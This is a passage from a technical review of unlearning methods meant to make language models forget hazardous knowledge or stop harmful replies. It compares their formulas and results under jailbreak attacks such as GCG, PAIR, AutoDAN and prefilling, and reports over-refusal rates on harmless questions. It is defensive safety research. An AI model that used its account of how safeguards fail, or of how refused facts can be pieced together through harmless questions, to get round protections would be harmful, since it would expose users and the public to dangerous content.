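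Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how large the sample has to be. The collection published with WMDP contains about 25,000 articles, but the original RMU runs used only the first 600. When they trained Zephyr-7B on a random 5% of the biology forget set, for longer than RMU's usual single pass, it forgot almost as much as with the full set. With 1%, reaching that level took more than 70 passes. Accuracy on MMLU held up in both cases.

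They traced much of the effect to keywords in the forget set. This would help explain why Hu and colleagues could lower an RMU model's accuracy on unrelated questions by putting terms from the forget documents into the wrong options. It also fits the loss of introductory virology, which shares many words with hazardous virology. The reliance on keywords that lets a sample represent a whole subject may therefore also damage neighbouring subjects.

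Pal and colleagues found that small samples were also enough for NPO. RMU covers a subject better than a list of sentences would, but it is still a targeted method, because somebody has to choose the subject and supply documents about it. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and the chemistry scores hardly changed. Knowledge of an unlisted danger with its own vocabulary would presumably survive too.

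### Hazardous knowledge and toxic text

RMU was designed to remove knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that harmful expression needs a different forget loss because models represent it differently from knowledge. According to research they cite, factual recall depends on particular tokens, such as the subject of a sentence, at particular depths in the model, while toxicity arises mostly in later layers, and preference training bypasses the parts of the model that promote toxicity but leaves them largely intact.

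For hazardous knowledge, they modified RMU in two ways. They replaced the squared distances with a loss based on the angle between vectors:

L_forget = average over forget-text tokens of 1 − cos(h(t), u)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, so the scale c has no effect on it. The retain loss also compares only directions. This is hard to reconcile with what Li and colleagues concluded, that RMU works by making activations longer. Changing either the direction or the length may be enough to disrupt the later layers.

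A reinforcement-learning algorithm also adjusts the retention weight α during training, because the best value varied so much between models. It moves α towards values that lower the total loss. This is a questionable guide, since reducing α lowers the total loss even if neither forgetting nor retention improves.

For toxic text, they first trained a probe at each of several layers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text is toxic, and its weights define a direction v in the space of activations. The forget loss then penalises the component of the activation along that direction:

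L_forget = average over toxic texts of Σᵢ (hᵢ · vᵢ)²

Here i runs over the chosen layers and hᵢ is the activation at the last token. If v = (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), the loss is 9. Moving the activation to (0, 4) reduces the loss to zero and leaves the second number unchanged, whereas RMU would replace both. The directions for different layers mostly had cosines below 0.5, so one direction could not be used for the whole model. The main experiments used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts.

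Atil and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion weights. The forget sets were the WMDP documents for knowledge and a public collection of toxic sentences for toxicity, with Wikitext as the retain set for both. They combined forgetting and utility into one score:

S = (1 − k_WMDP) × k_MMLU for knowledge, and S = (1 − toxicity) × k_MMLU for toxic text

where k is accuracy corrected for guessing, (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. An untouched model with 60% on WMDP and 65% on MMLU would score 0.28 for knowledge. If it forgot everything hazardous and nothing else, it would score 0.53. Their results were:

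| Model and task | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, knowledge | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, knowledge | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B, knowledge | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B, toxicity | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
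| Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B, toxicity | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The new knowledge method scored highest on three models but scored 0.00 on Llama3.1-8B. That zero implies that the model's accuracy on MMLU fell to about chance, because the other factor in the score would be zero only if the model answered every WMDP question correctly. Adaptive RMU also scored 0.00, on Mistral-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new method scored only 0.03 higher than the original model.

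RMU looks surprisingly weak here, with a clear improvement only on Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B was made from Mistral-7B, so RMU's original settings may suit Mistral-7B unusually well. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to reduce Llama3-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology almost to chance, and Llama3-8B is closely related to one of the models on which RMU failed here. Poor tuning therefore seems at least as likely to explain the weak results as a weakness in RMU's loss.

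The evidence on toxicity is more consistent. When Atil and colleagues reused their knowledge objective for toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the probe method. RMU left the combined toxicity score unchanged or slightly worse on all four models. In further tests on Llama3.1-8B, changing one or two layers barely affected toxicity. Changing three or more worked better, especially if they included middle and late layers.

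A developer therefore can't assume that a method that lowers WMDP scores will also make a model less abusive. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the two methods matters, because they differ in the target, the number of layers and the tokens they act on, and Atil and colleagues did not try the probe loss on hazardous knowledge. The probes and the classifier that judged the outputs both come from TRuST, a toxicity dataset that two of the three researchers helped to create, and another classifier might find a smaller improvement. Even the largest reduction, 24%, would leave a model that still produces a good deal of toxic text when prompted for it.

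## Reaching unseen harmful requests from a limited set of examples

One broad approach trains a model to unlearn a sample of harmful answers and relies on the effect spreading to requests outside the sample. Three of the main methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers tested them on models that are now old, but researchers still use the methods for comparison.

### Training on mismatched answers

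Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, assumed that a developer has examples of harmful answers but no good answers to replace them. They thought it more urgent to stop dangerous replies than to produce helpful refusals, so they accepted a model that responds to harmful questions with blank space or nonsense. Their training combines three losses:

- gradient ascent on the harmful answer, given the question
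- ordinary training on an irrelevant, harmless answer to the same question, which they call random mismatch
- a KL penalty for changing the original model's predictions on harmless questions

The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Training used 1,000 batches of one or two examples each. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to 200 questions from the forget set and 200 unseen questions from the same dataset.

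| Model | Original (seen / unseen) | Gradient ascent | With random mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47 / 53 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 / 51.5 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 |

Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of teaching a model people's preferences. After this training, 7.5% of its replies to unseen questions were harmful, compared with 3% after gradient ascent, which took about 2% of the computing time. But gradient ascent achieved its low rate mostly by making the model produce whitespace or strings of repeated characters. When they used "I can't assist it" as the replacement answer, the rate of harmful replies was the same and the replies were readable.

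They also found that the loss on the forget set was a poor guide to when to stop unlearning. After about 200 batches it had risen above 60, which means the model had a negligible probability of producing the forget-set responses, but it still answered harmful questions offensively. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches, so a developer who watches only the loss could stop much too early.

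Yao and colleagues conclude from the results on unseen questions that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to tell PKU-SafeRLHF questions from TruthfulQA questions and to give blank answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF ones. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about their experiment on false answers, saying that the model only needs to classify which questions to answer. Testing the models on harmless questions in the style of PKU-SafeRLHF would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

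Other researchers later confirmed the low harmful rates but not the claim that the models stayed useful. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, at most 5% of replies to unseen questions were harmful with either version of the method. But the perplexity of the models' replies to normal questions rose above 1,000, compared with about 20 to 32 for the original models.

### Training harmful behaviour in and subtracting it

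The same paper introduced selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), which begins by making a copy of the model more harmful. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_bad for those of the harmful copy, the unlearned model has the weights

θ_u = θ₀ − (θ_bad − θ₀)

For example, if harmful training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, SKU sets it to 0.47. Small changes in opposite directions usually have opposite effects, so subtracting a change that made harmful answers more probable should make them less probable.

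Three losses shape the harmful copy. The first trains it on harmful questions with their harmful answers. The second trains it on the same questions with harmful answers to other questions, so that it learns a wider range of harmful responses. The third applies to normal questions and is meant to protect the final model's usefulness. The researchers used the same two datasets as Yao and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge. This table shows their results for Llama 2 7B:

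| Version | Harmful replies, seen | Harmful replies, unseen | Perplexity on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Subtraction, first loss only | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU without mismatched harmful answers | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the loss on normal questions | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 |
| Full SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |

Most of the improvement over simple subtraction came from the mismatched answers. These can't teach the copy how to answer a particular question, because they answer a different one. SKU may therefore mostly subtract a general tendency to respond to harmful questions with harmful text, which would explain why the effect extends so easily to unseen questions.

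The purpose of the third loss is less clear. According to the paper, it pushes the copy's predictions on normal questions away from the original model's, and the subtraction then reverses the damage. But divergence from the original model is lowest at the original weights and, for small changes, rises about equally in both directions. Subtracting a change that damages normal answers would therefore do about as much damage as adding it. The printed formulas reverse the sign twice, which would keep the copy close to the original on normal questions. That would make more sense and fit the results in the table.

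Even with this loss, the model's normal answers changed considerably. Their BLEURT score, which measures similarity in meaning to the original model's answers, fell from 0.85 to −1.21. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone lowered it to −0.85, so unlearning accounts for only part of the drop. The researchers left testing SKU against jailbreak prompts for future work.

### Forgetting answers under random prefixes and suffixes

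Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed *Eraser* specifically to defend against jailbreak prompts. They reasoned that such prompts surround a harmful question with other text, so during training they put randomly generated text before and after each question and used gradient ascent on the answer. They changed the random text on every pass through the data to teach the model not to give the answer, whatever text surrounded the question.

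The experiments started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already had safety training, and 520 harmful queries from the AdvBench dataset. An uncensored model supplied the harmful answers, on the assumption that different answers to the same question have much in common.

Two further losses protect what the model should keep. After unlearning how to make a bomb, a model could no longer list the specific uses of potassium nitrate, although the original model had listed nine. Lu and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to extract the things and materials named in the harmful answers, generated ordinary questions about them, and trained the model to answer as the original did. They also trained it to preserve the original model's refusals of the plain harmful questions. The full loss is

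L = max(0, γ + L_f) + L_h + L_r

where L_f is the gradient-ascent loss, L_h preserves general knowledge and L_r preserves refusals. The threshold γ stops the forgetting once L_f falls below −γ, while the other two losses continue to repair the model.

Lu and colleagues used γ = 2. Their printed formula sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, but the reported values make sense only as an average per token. On that reading, forgetting stops when a typical token in a harmful answer still has a probability of about e⁻², or 0.14. This is very mild compared with the loss of over 60 that Yao and colleagues found insufficient. A long answer would be improbable as a whole, but the model might well continue one if an attacker supplied the beginning. Lu and colleagues did not test this attack.

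The tests included four other jailbreak methods. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and PAP rewrites the request to make it more persuasive. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the training questions and for 417 reworded questions on the same topics.

| Attack | Original, training questions | Eraser, training questions | Original, reworded | Eraser, reworded |
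|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 19.6% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 0.5% |
| AutoDAN | 24.6% | 2.9% | 44.4% | 6.0% |
| GCG | 40.6% | 8.3% | 17.7% | 1.7% |
| PAP | 67.3% | 8.8% | 77.0% | 8.2% |

Average accuracy on seven general tests hardly changed, going from 63.6% to 63.8%. The results on the 417 questions are good evidence that the effect reached new jailbreak prompts and wordings, but much weaker evidence about unseen kinds of harm, because the questions combined topics from the training data with three new ways of asking.

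Lu and colleagues also compared Eraser with the method by Yao and colleagues, which made the model more vulnerable to AIM, at 30% on the training questions. But Lu and colleagues stopped that training at a threshold of 2, long before the point where Yao and colleagues had found the method effective, so the comparison shows little about how well it works with full training.

A control experiment in the same paper is more useful. Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens, which contain no knowledge to forget.

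| Version | General tests | ASR under AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradient ascent on random tokens | 61.7% | 5.4% |
| Full Eraser with random tokens | 63.6% | 19.0% |
| Full Eraser with harmful answers | 63.8% | 0.6% |

Gradient ascent on meaningless text reduced the ASR by nearly three-quarters and lowered scores on general tests by only about two points. The model had probably become worse at following all instructions, including harmful ones. When the other losses restored its general ability, the protection disappeared. A low ASR with a small loss of utility is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything harmful. When the training data contained harmful answers, Eraser kept both the protection and the general ability, so the content of those answers mattered.

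Later results make Eraser look less dependable. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues retested SKU and Eraser on four newer models, which they also trained for medical use. Under unseen jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 12% for SKU and from 0.3% to 45% for Eraser.

### One hundred questions and no jailbreak prompts

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed NPO, used a much smaller forget set. They took 200 harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, then randomly selected 100 for training and kept the rest for testing. They generated the harmful answers with an uncensored model and the refusals with GPT-4o. The training data also included 1,000 harmless conversations, but no jailbreak prompts.

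Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO on the harmful answers with ordinary training on the refusals and the harmless conversations:

L = α × L_NPO + γ × L_refusal + L_harmless

Here α and γ set the weights of the first two losses. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a light extension of NPO and consider their main contribution to be showing how far unlearning spreads. They compared it with other methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested it on Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a 2025 version of the paper.

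The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns of figures show the ASR on unseen questions. The hand-written jailbreaks are ten fixed prompts, PAIR uses another model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and prefilling forces the reply to begin with a phrase such as "Here's how to". The fifth column shows the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions that the model refused, and the last shows the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen questions.

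| Method | Hand-written | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless refused | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% | 1.7 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1% | 34% | 48% | 12% | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2% | 2% | 14% | 0% | 35.6% | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% | 34,000 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% | 1,760,000 |
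| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% | 589,000 |

The "no defence" model was also fine-tuned on the harmless conversations, which may have weakened its original safety training. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because they all used the same conversations. Safe Unlearning protected the model almost as well on unseen questions as on the training questions, where the ASR was 0.1% for hand-written jailbreaks and 14% for PAIR. The model's MMLU accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% without a defence. On Qwen2.5-32B, Safe Unlearning reduced the ASR on unseen questions with hand-written jailbreaks from 42.7% to 0.2%.

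However, Safe Unlearning made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly 30% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with only 7.2% for Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues think that including such questions in training would greatly reduce the problem. Circuit Breaker, which changes the internal activations for harmful answers until they are perpendicular to the original ones, gave Llama similar protection with far fewer of these refusals, but it more often produced gibberish in response to harmful requests. The PAIR results come from only 100 questions, so the difference between 7% and 15% may be partly luck.

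DPO with a small β did about as well as the unlearning methods, although developers normally use it for refusal training. Zhang and colleagues call a method unlearning if it greatly lowers the probability of harmful answers, so DPO qualifies only at some settings. Attack tests alone can't show whether a developer has used unlearning or strong preference training.

### Why the effect might spread

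Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the similarity of harmful answers. Jailbreak prompts can greatly change the input for a given question, but the answer stays much the same. A model that has learned only to recognise harmful questions can therefore miss a disguised one. Making the answer itself improbable should prevent the model from giving it, whether or not the question is disguised.

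The effect could reach other questions in two ways. Harmful answers often share phrases and steps, so suppressing a step in one answer also suppresses it in others. The model may also represent harmful answers to different questions similarly, so that changing some affects the rest. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the original models' final-layer activations in two dimensions, harmful and harmless answers formed separate clusters, which supports the second explanation.

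They also measured the probability of certain tokens in Llama's answers before and after unlearning:

| Text | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step involving a fake ID | In training set | 0.42 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A similar step involving a false ID | Unseen, harmful | 0.15 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| "criminal", in a step not seen in training | Unseen, harmful | 0.51 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "Here", opening the answer | Unseen, harmful | 0.23 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
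| "Here", opening the answer | Harmless | 0.934 | 0.928 |

The two ID examples support the explanation based on shared steps. The model avoided opening with "Here" after a harmful question but did so as before after a harmless one, so it must still distinguish the two kinds of request. This weakens the contrast with refusal training, since Safe Unlearning also seems to depend partly on recognising what the user wants.

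The effect can't be limited to suppressing the opening of harmful answers, though that alone would stop many of them, because prefilling supplies the opening and still failed on all the unseen questions. The perplexities also indicate broader suppression. For one answer's perplexity to rise from 1.7 to 589,000 through token probabilities falling to about 10⁻¹¹, roughly half of its tokens would have to fall that far. However, the perplexity figures may exaggerate how far the suppression spreads. The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for training and testing, so Llama may have learned to avoid that model's style as well as harmful content. The attack results avoid this problem because Llama writes its own replies.

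The evidence for clustering is weaker. A two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between points, and clusters in the original model don't show that unlearning spread because of them. A better test would measure how similar each unseen answer is to the training answers and check whether the most similar ones become the least probable. Another would leave whole categories of harm out of training. The experiment split a mixed set of questions at random, so the training half probably covered many of the same kinds of harm as the test half. It is therefore probably a weak test of whether unlearning theft also removes bomb-making, as the paper's title suggests.

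The failures fit the idea of shared content better. Many of the successful PAIR attacks asked for persuasive articles, such as one claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. Two such articles can use entirely different arguments, so they may have less in common than two sets of bomb-making instructions, which share many steps. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Llama model with 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a benchmark covering 16 risk categories. Failures were common for discrimination, child harm and hate, where the harm is often implicit, and for privacy and sexual content, where it depends on context or policy. A developer should therefore expect less protection against these kinds of harmful expression than against requests for instructions.

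Safe Unlearning without the refusal loss still stopped harmful answers, but the models responded with meaningless repetition. This result and the poor results of refusal fine-tuning suggest that lowering the probability of harmful answers provides most of the protection and that the refusal examples mainly make the replies readable.

The DPO results complicate this account. With a large β, DPO reduced the success of hand-written jailbreaks on unseen questions from 67.8% to 24.1%, even though the perplexity of harmful answers rose only from 1.7 to 2.2. A model can therefore become much safer in ordinary use while remaining quite likely to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

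### Starting from the model's own harmful outputs

The methods above use a fixed collection of harmful answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, instead start with what the model produces. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and score its reply for harm. The score is a weighted average of an external classifier's estimate and the model's own judgement of the reply.
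2. If the score exceeds a threshold, estimate how much the MLPs contributed to each token and select the token with the highest harm score.
3. Find the layer where an intervention lowers that token's probability most.
4. Edit that layer's weights so that it produces a different output for the harmful token, while limiting the change for inputs it should preserve.

The procedure treats each MLP as a memory. An input activates some stored patterns more strongly than others, and the MLP adds the vectors associated with these patterns to its output. Let K be the layer's input at the harmful token, K_c the inputs to preserve, and E the difference between the desired output and the current one. The change to the weights is

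Δ = E Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

where λ sets how strongly the edit protects the inputs in K_c. Suppose λ = 1 and there is one input to preserve. If K = (1, 0) and K_c = (0, 1), the edit makes the full change E for the harmful input and none for the other. If K_c is (1, 0.01), which is almost the same as K, the edit still makes the full change for K and none for K_c. But it can separate them only by greatly amplifying the small difference in their second numbers, and the output for an unprotected input such as (0, 1) would then change 100 times as much as the output for K. The edit is therefore likely to do less damage elsewhere when the model represents harmful and harmless uses of a word quite differently.

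SafeLLM adds a way to find harmful answers that nobody has collected, and it makes a small, calculated edit instead of retraining many layers. It still needs someone to supply prompts that elicit the harm and a classifier to recognise it. The subtle and context-dependent harms that were difficult for Safe Unlearning would probably be difficult for this classifier too.

Li and colleagues report that SafeLLM greatly reduces the attack success rate on Vicuna, LLaMA and GPT-J, resists unseen attacks better than refusal fine-tuning and DPO, and preserves general performance. They also call the forgetting irreversible, but even an attack success rate of zero wouldn't establish that, because someone with the weights might restore the behaviour by further training.

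### Unseen requests and underlying facts

A model that stops answering unseen requests may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Yao and colleagues, the SKU paper and Lu and colleagues measured how harmful the models' replies were, but none of them tested whether the facts in the forgotten answers remained. Zhang and colleagues came closer by measuring the probability of harmful answers, but a model that assigns a low probability to an answer to one question might still answer a different question about the same facts.

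The spread to unseen requests is a reason to doubt that these methods remove facts. A forget set about theft contains almost no information about the chemistry of explosives. If unlearning it stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb, the most plausible reason is that the two answers share something else, such as compliance with a dangerous request. Unlearning could still damage facts that happen to depend on the same weights, but nothing in the training would direct that damage at the facts about explosives.

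Some methods deliberately preserve the facts. Eraser trains the model to keep answering questions about the materials named in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions related to the harmful content and found that the unlearned versions of Llama and Mistral still usefully answered 97% and 99% of them. After training on an example about contaminating a city's water supply, Llama could still explain how such a system distributes water. This helps ordinary users, but someone who asked a series of harmless-looking questions might be able to collect much of what the model would refuse to provide in one answer.

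To test whether unlearning has removed the knowledge behind unseen harmful requests, a developer could break each harmful answer into separate facts and test the model on them in harmless questions and in multiple-choice form. If the model answers these correctly but refuses the original request, unlearning has changed its response to the request without removing the facts. If it answers them incorrectly but remains accurate on neighbouring subjects, that is some evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

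## Keeping one domain and forgetting everything else

All the methods so far need someone to collect or elicit examples of harm. Exclusive Unlearning, which Sasaki and colleagues published in April 2026, needs only examples of what the model should keep, such as medical questions with good answers. Training makes the model's predictions on other text close to random. The developer doesn't have to foresee harmful requests, because the model loses much of its ability to answer anything outside the chosen domain, harmful or not.

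### Forget data without a list

Training still needs text to forget, and the model generates it. Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, with markers where the user's message and the model's reply begin. Sasaki and colleagues give the model the template up to the start of the user's message and have it generate a 64-token message. They then add the reply marker and have it generate a 128-token answer. They do this 40,000 times, which produces conversations without anyone having to choose the subjects. They reason that a model's knowledge and abilities appear in the text it generates.

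To make the text more varied, they sample at a temperature of 2.0, which means dividing every logit by 2 before converting to probabilities. If the model would normally give four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it now gives them about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. They also limit each choice to the 100 most probable tokens, which keeps the text from becoming noise.

### Pushing predictions towards uniform

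The forgetting loss is the average log-probability of the model's own texts. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it satisfies

average of log p(x) = KL(p ‖ u) − T log V

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The last term is constant, so lowering the loss moves the model's predictions closer to uniform. It also raises their entropy, which is the average of −log p.

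The identity is easy to check for a single position if the four tokens above are the whole vocabulary. The average of log p is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.94. The divergence from uniform is 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.25), or about 0.45 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Subtracting log 4 (about 1.39) gives −0.94 again.

A programmer could easily implement this formula wrongly by sampling a token, treating it as fixed training data and lowering its log-probability. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.7. When it is sampled, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When another token is sampled, the gradient with respect to that same logit is −0.7. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and the same holds for every logit and every distribution because the probabilities add up to 1. Training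 would therefore start with no consistent direction. If the samples came from a frozen copy of the model, the gradients would stop cancelling once the trained model had drifted away from the copy, but the method would then be gradient ascent, with no stopping point.

The loss therefore has to use the probabilities of all the tokens at each position, not only the sampled one. The appendix to the April paper describes it this way, as the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the uniform distribution. The team gave an explicit formula in an earlier Japanese conference paper without peer review, *排他的逆学習* (2026), by 佐々木 (Sasaki), 中山 (Nakayama) and colleagues. They take text generated by the original model, because the trained model gradually loses the ability to write normally, and at each position calculate the cross-entropy

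ℓ = −(1/V) × Σ_j log p_j

The gradient with respect to the logit of token j is p_j − 1/V. In the example it is 0.45 for the most probable token and −0.15 for each of the others, so training lowers the first logit and raises the rest until all four probabilities are 0.25.

The two papers measure the divergence in opposite directions. Both measures are lowest at the uniform distribution, but their gradients are very different when the model is very confident. If the four probabilities were 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the gradient on the first logit would be about 0.75 with the Japanese formula and about 0.02 with the entropy formula. The Japanese formula is probably safer to implement, since the entropy formula hardly moves the predictions that most need to change.

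Yuan and colleagues had already used a uniform target, which keeps the loss from diverging, but they applied it to a listed forget set. 佐々木 and colleagues considered this stability essential when forgetting so much. When they used gradient ascent instead, medical and mathematical performance fell far below the original model's. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) also rejects gradient ascent and proposes a bounded loss that flattens the model's outputs on the forget set.

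### The balance with retention

For the domain to be kept, Sasaki and colleagues use ordinary fine-tuning. The full loss is

L = λ × L_forget + (1 − λ) × L_retain

Here λ is the weight of forgetting, whereas in the earlier formulas it was the weight of retention. For most models λ was 0.6, which corresponds to a retention weight of about 0.67 in the earlier notation. For one model in the medical experiments it was 0.95, or about 0.05 in the earlier notation.

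*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* argues against such weighted sums because the model is already good at the retained tasks when unlearning begins, so it would be enough to reduce the forgetting loss without letting the retention loss rise above its initial level. This makes sense for preserving an existing ability, but Sasaki and colleagues also want the model to get better at medicine or mathematics during training, which such a limit would not ensure.

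### Turning gibberish into a refusal

After training, a question outside the domain produces a stream of unrelated words. To avoid showing this to users, the program generates 256 tokens, picks 32 positions at random and calculates

Δ = | average of KL(p ‖ u) − log V |

If the result indicates that the model has forgotten how to answer, the program replaces the text with "I can't answer the instruction."

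Since KL(p ‖ u) equals log V minus the entropy, Δ is the average entropy at the 32 positions. The threshold is 5.0, so the program must be refusing when Δ is above it. An entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a choice among about 148 equally likely tokens. A uniform distribution over Llama 3.2's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.8, so a reply can count as forgotten while its predictions are still far from uniform. The published samples of gibberish contain the word "calming" repeatedly, along with "hypertension", "cholesterol" and "arterial". A uniform choice from the whole vocabulary would almost never produce such a pattern.

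This probably does little harm in practice, because nobody could follow instructions in which each word was chosen at random from 148 options. Thresholds of 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0 gave nearly the same attack success rates on Llama-3.2-1B, so few harmful replies seem to fall near the cutoff. Because of the check, a chatbot can't display its answer word by word as it writes unless the developer adapts the procedure to decide earlier.

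### Medical and mathematical results

Sasaki and colleagues trained four models with one to seven billion parameters on 40,000 examples from either MedInstruct-52k (medical instructions with answers) or MetaMathQA (a similar set for mathematics). They compared Exclusive Unlearning with DPO, Eraser, SKU and gradient ascent on harmful answers, which is a plain list-based method. The four comparison methods used the same data for the retained domain, plus 40,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

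The harmfulness tests used 100 questions from one source and 217 from another. Combining each question with each of 20 jailbreak prompts not used in training gave one set of 2,000 prompts and another of 4,340. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to these two sets after medical training.

| Version | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 / 51.1 | 18.1 / 10.2 | 14.2 / 11.1 | 29.2 / 26.6 |
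| Medical fine-tuning only | 48.6 / 52.6 | 60.3 / 58.9 | 39.2 / 52.6 | 45.9 / 45.6 |
| DPO | 6.7 / 5.3 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 20.8 / 20.1 | 28.6 / 25.8 |
| List-based unlearning | 21.0 / 22.9 | 25.5 / 23.3 | 22.5 / 22.9 | 42.1 / 41.9 |
| Eraser | 17.2 / 16.0 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 45.1 / 40.3 |
| SKU | 11.9 / 10.9 | 7.6 / 5.7 | 6.2 / 5.7 | 7.0 / 6.5 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 |

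List-based unlearning cut the rate of harmful replies to 0% for the plain questions on all four models, but many jailbreak prompts still worked. Exclusive Unlearning prevented nearly all harmful replies to both the plain questions and the jailbreak prompts. Even its 0.3% rate on Llama-3.2-1B is about 13 of the 4,340 prompts.

Medical fine-tuning by itself made three of the four models much easier to jailbreak, even though the training data were ordinary medical instructions. It also made Llama-3.2-1B give harmful replies to plain questions more often, with the share rising from 7.0% to 16.0% on one set and from 8.8% to 19.4% on the other. A company that specialises a model therefore has a safety problem even if it doesn't want to unlearn anything.

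The models kept most of their medical ability. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice medical tests fell from 36.7% to 36.1% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 50.6% to 47.5% on OLMo-2-7B, and rose from 33.9% to 35.4% on OLMo-2-1B. For the original Llama-3.2-3B, the paper gives 42.9% in one place and 47.7% in another. The lower figure also appears as a result of Exclusive Unlearning with a different λ, so it may be a copying error. If the higher figure is right, unlearning lowered this model's accuracy by about three points. The same model scored 50.1% after DPO, compared with 44.7% after Exclusive Unlearning, and jailbreaks against the DPO version still succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Some developers of medical software might reasonably prefer that result.

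Sasaki and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade written answers to 1,000 real patient queries from 1 to 5. Models scored almost the same after Exclusive Unlearning as after medical fine-tuning alone. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, averaged 3.46 after unlearning and 3.44 after fine-tuning alone, up from 3.14 for the original model. Much of this improvement came from shorter answers. OLMo-2-7B's usefulness score fell from 3.08 to 2.65 after unlearning, and fine-tuning alone lowered it just as much. The best accuracy score after unlearning was 3.63, and a score of 3 means that an answer contains at least one clear medical error, so none of these models should advise patients unsupervised, with or without unlearning.

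In the maths experiments, list-based unlearning sometimes did equally well. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the percentage of harmful replies to the first jailbreak set.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, list-based | GSM8K, exclusive | Harmful, list-based | Harmful, exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.1 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
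| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
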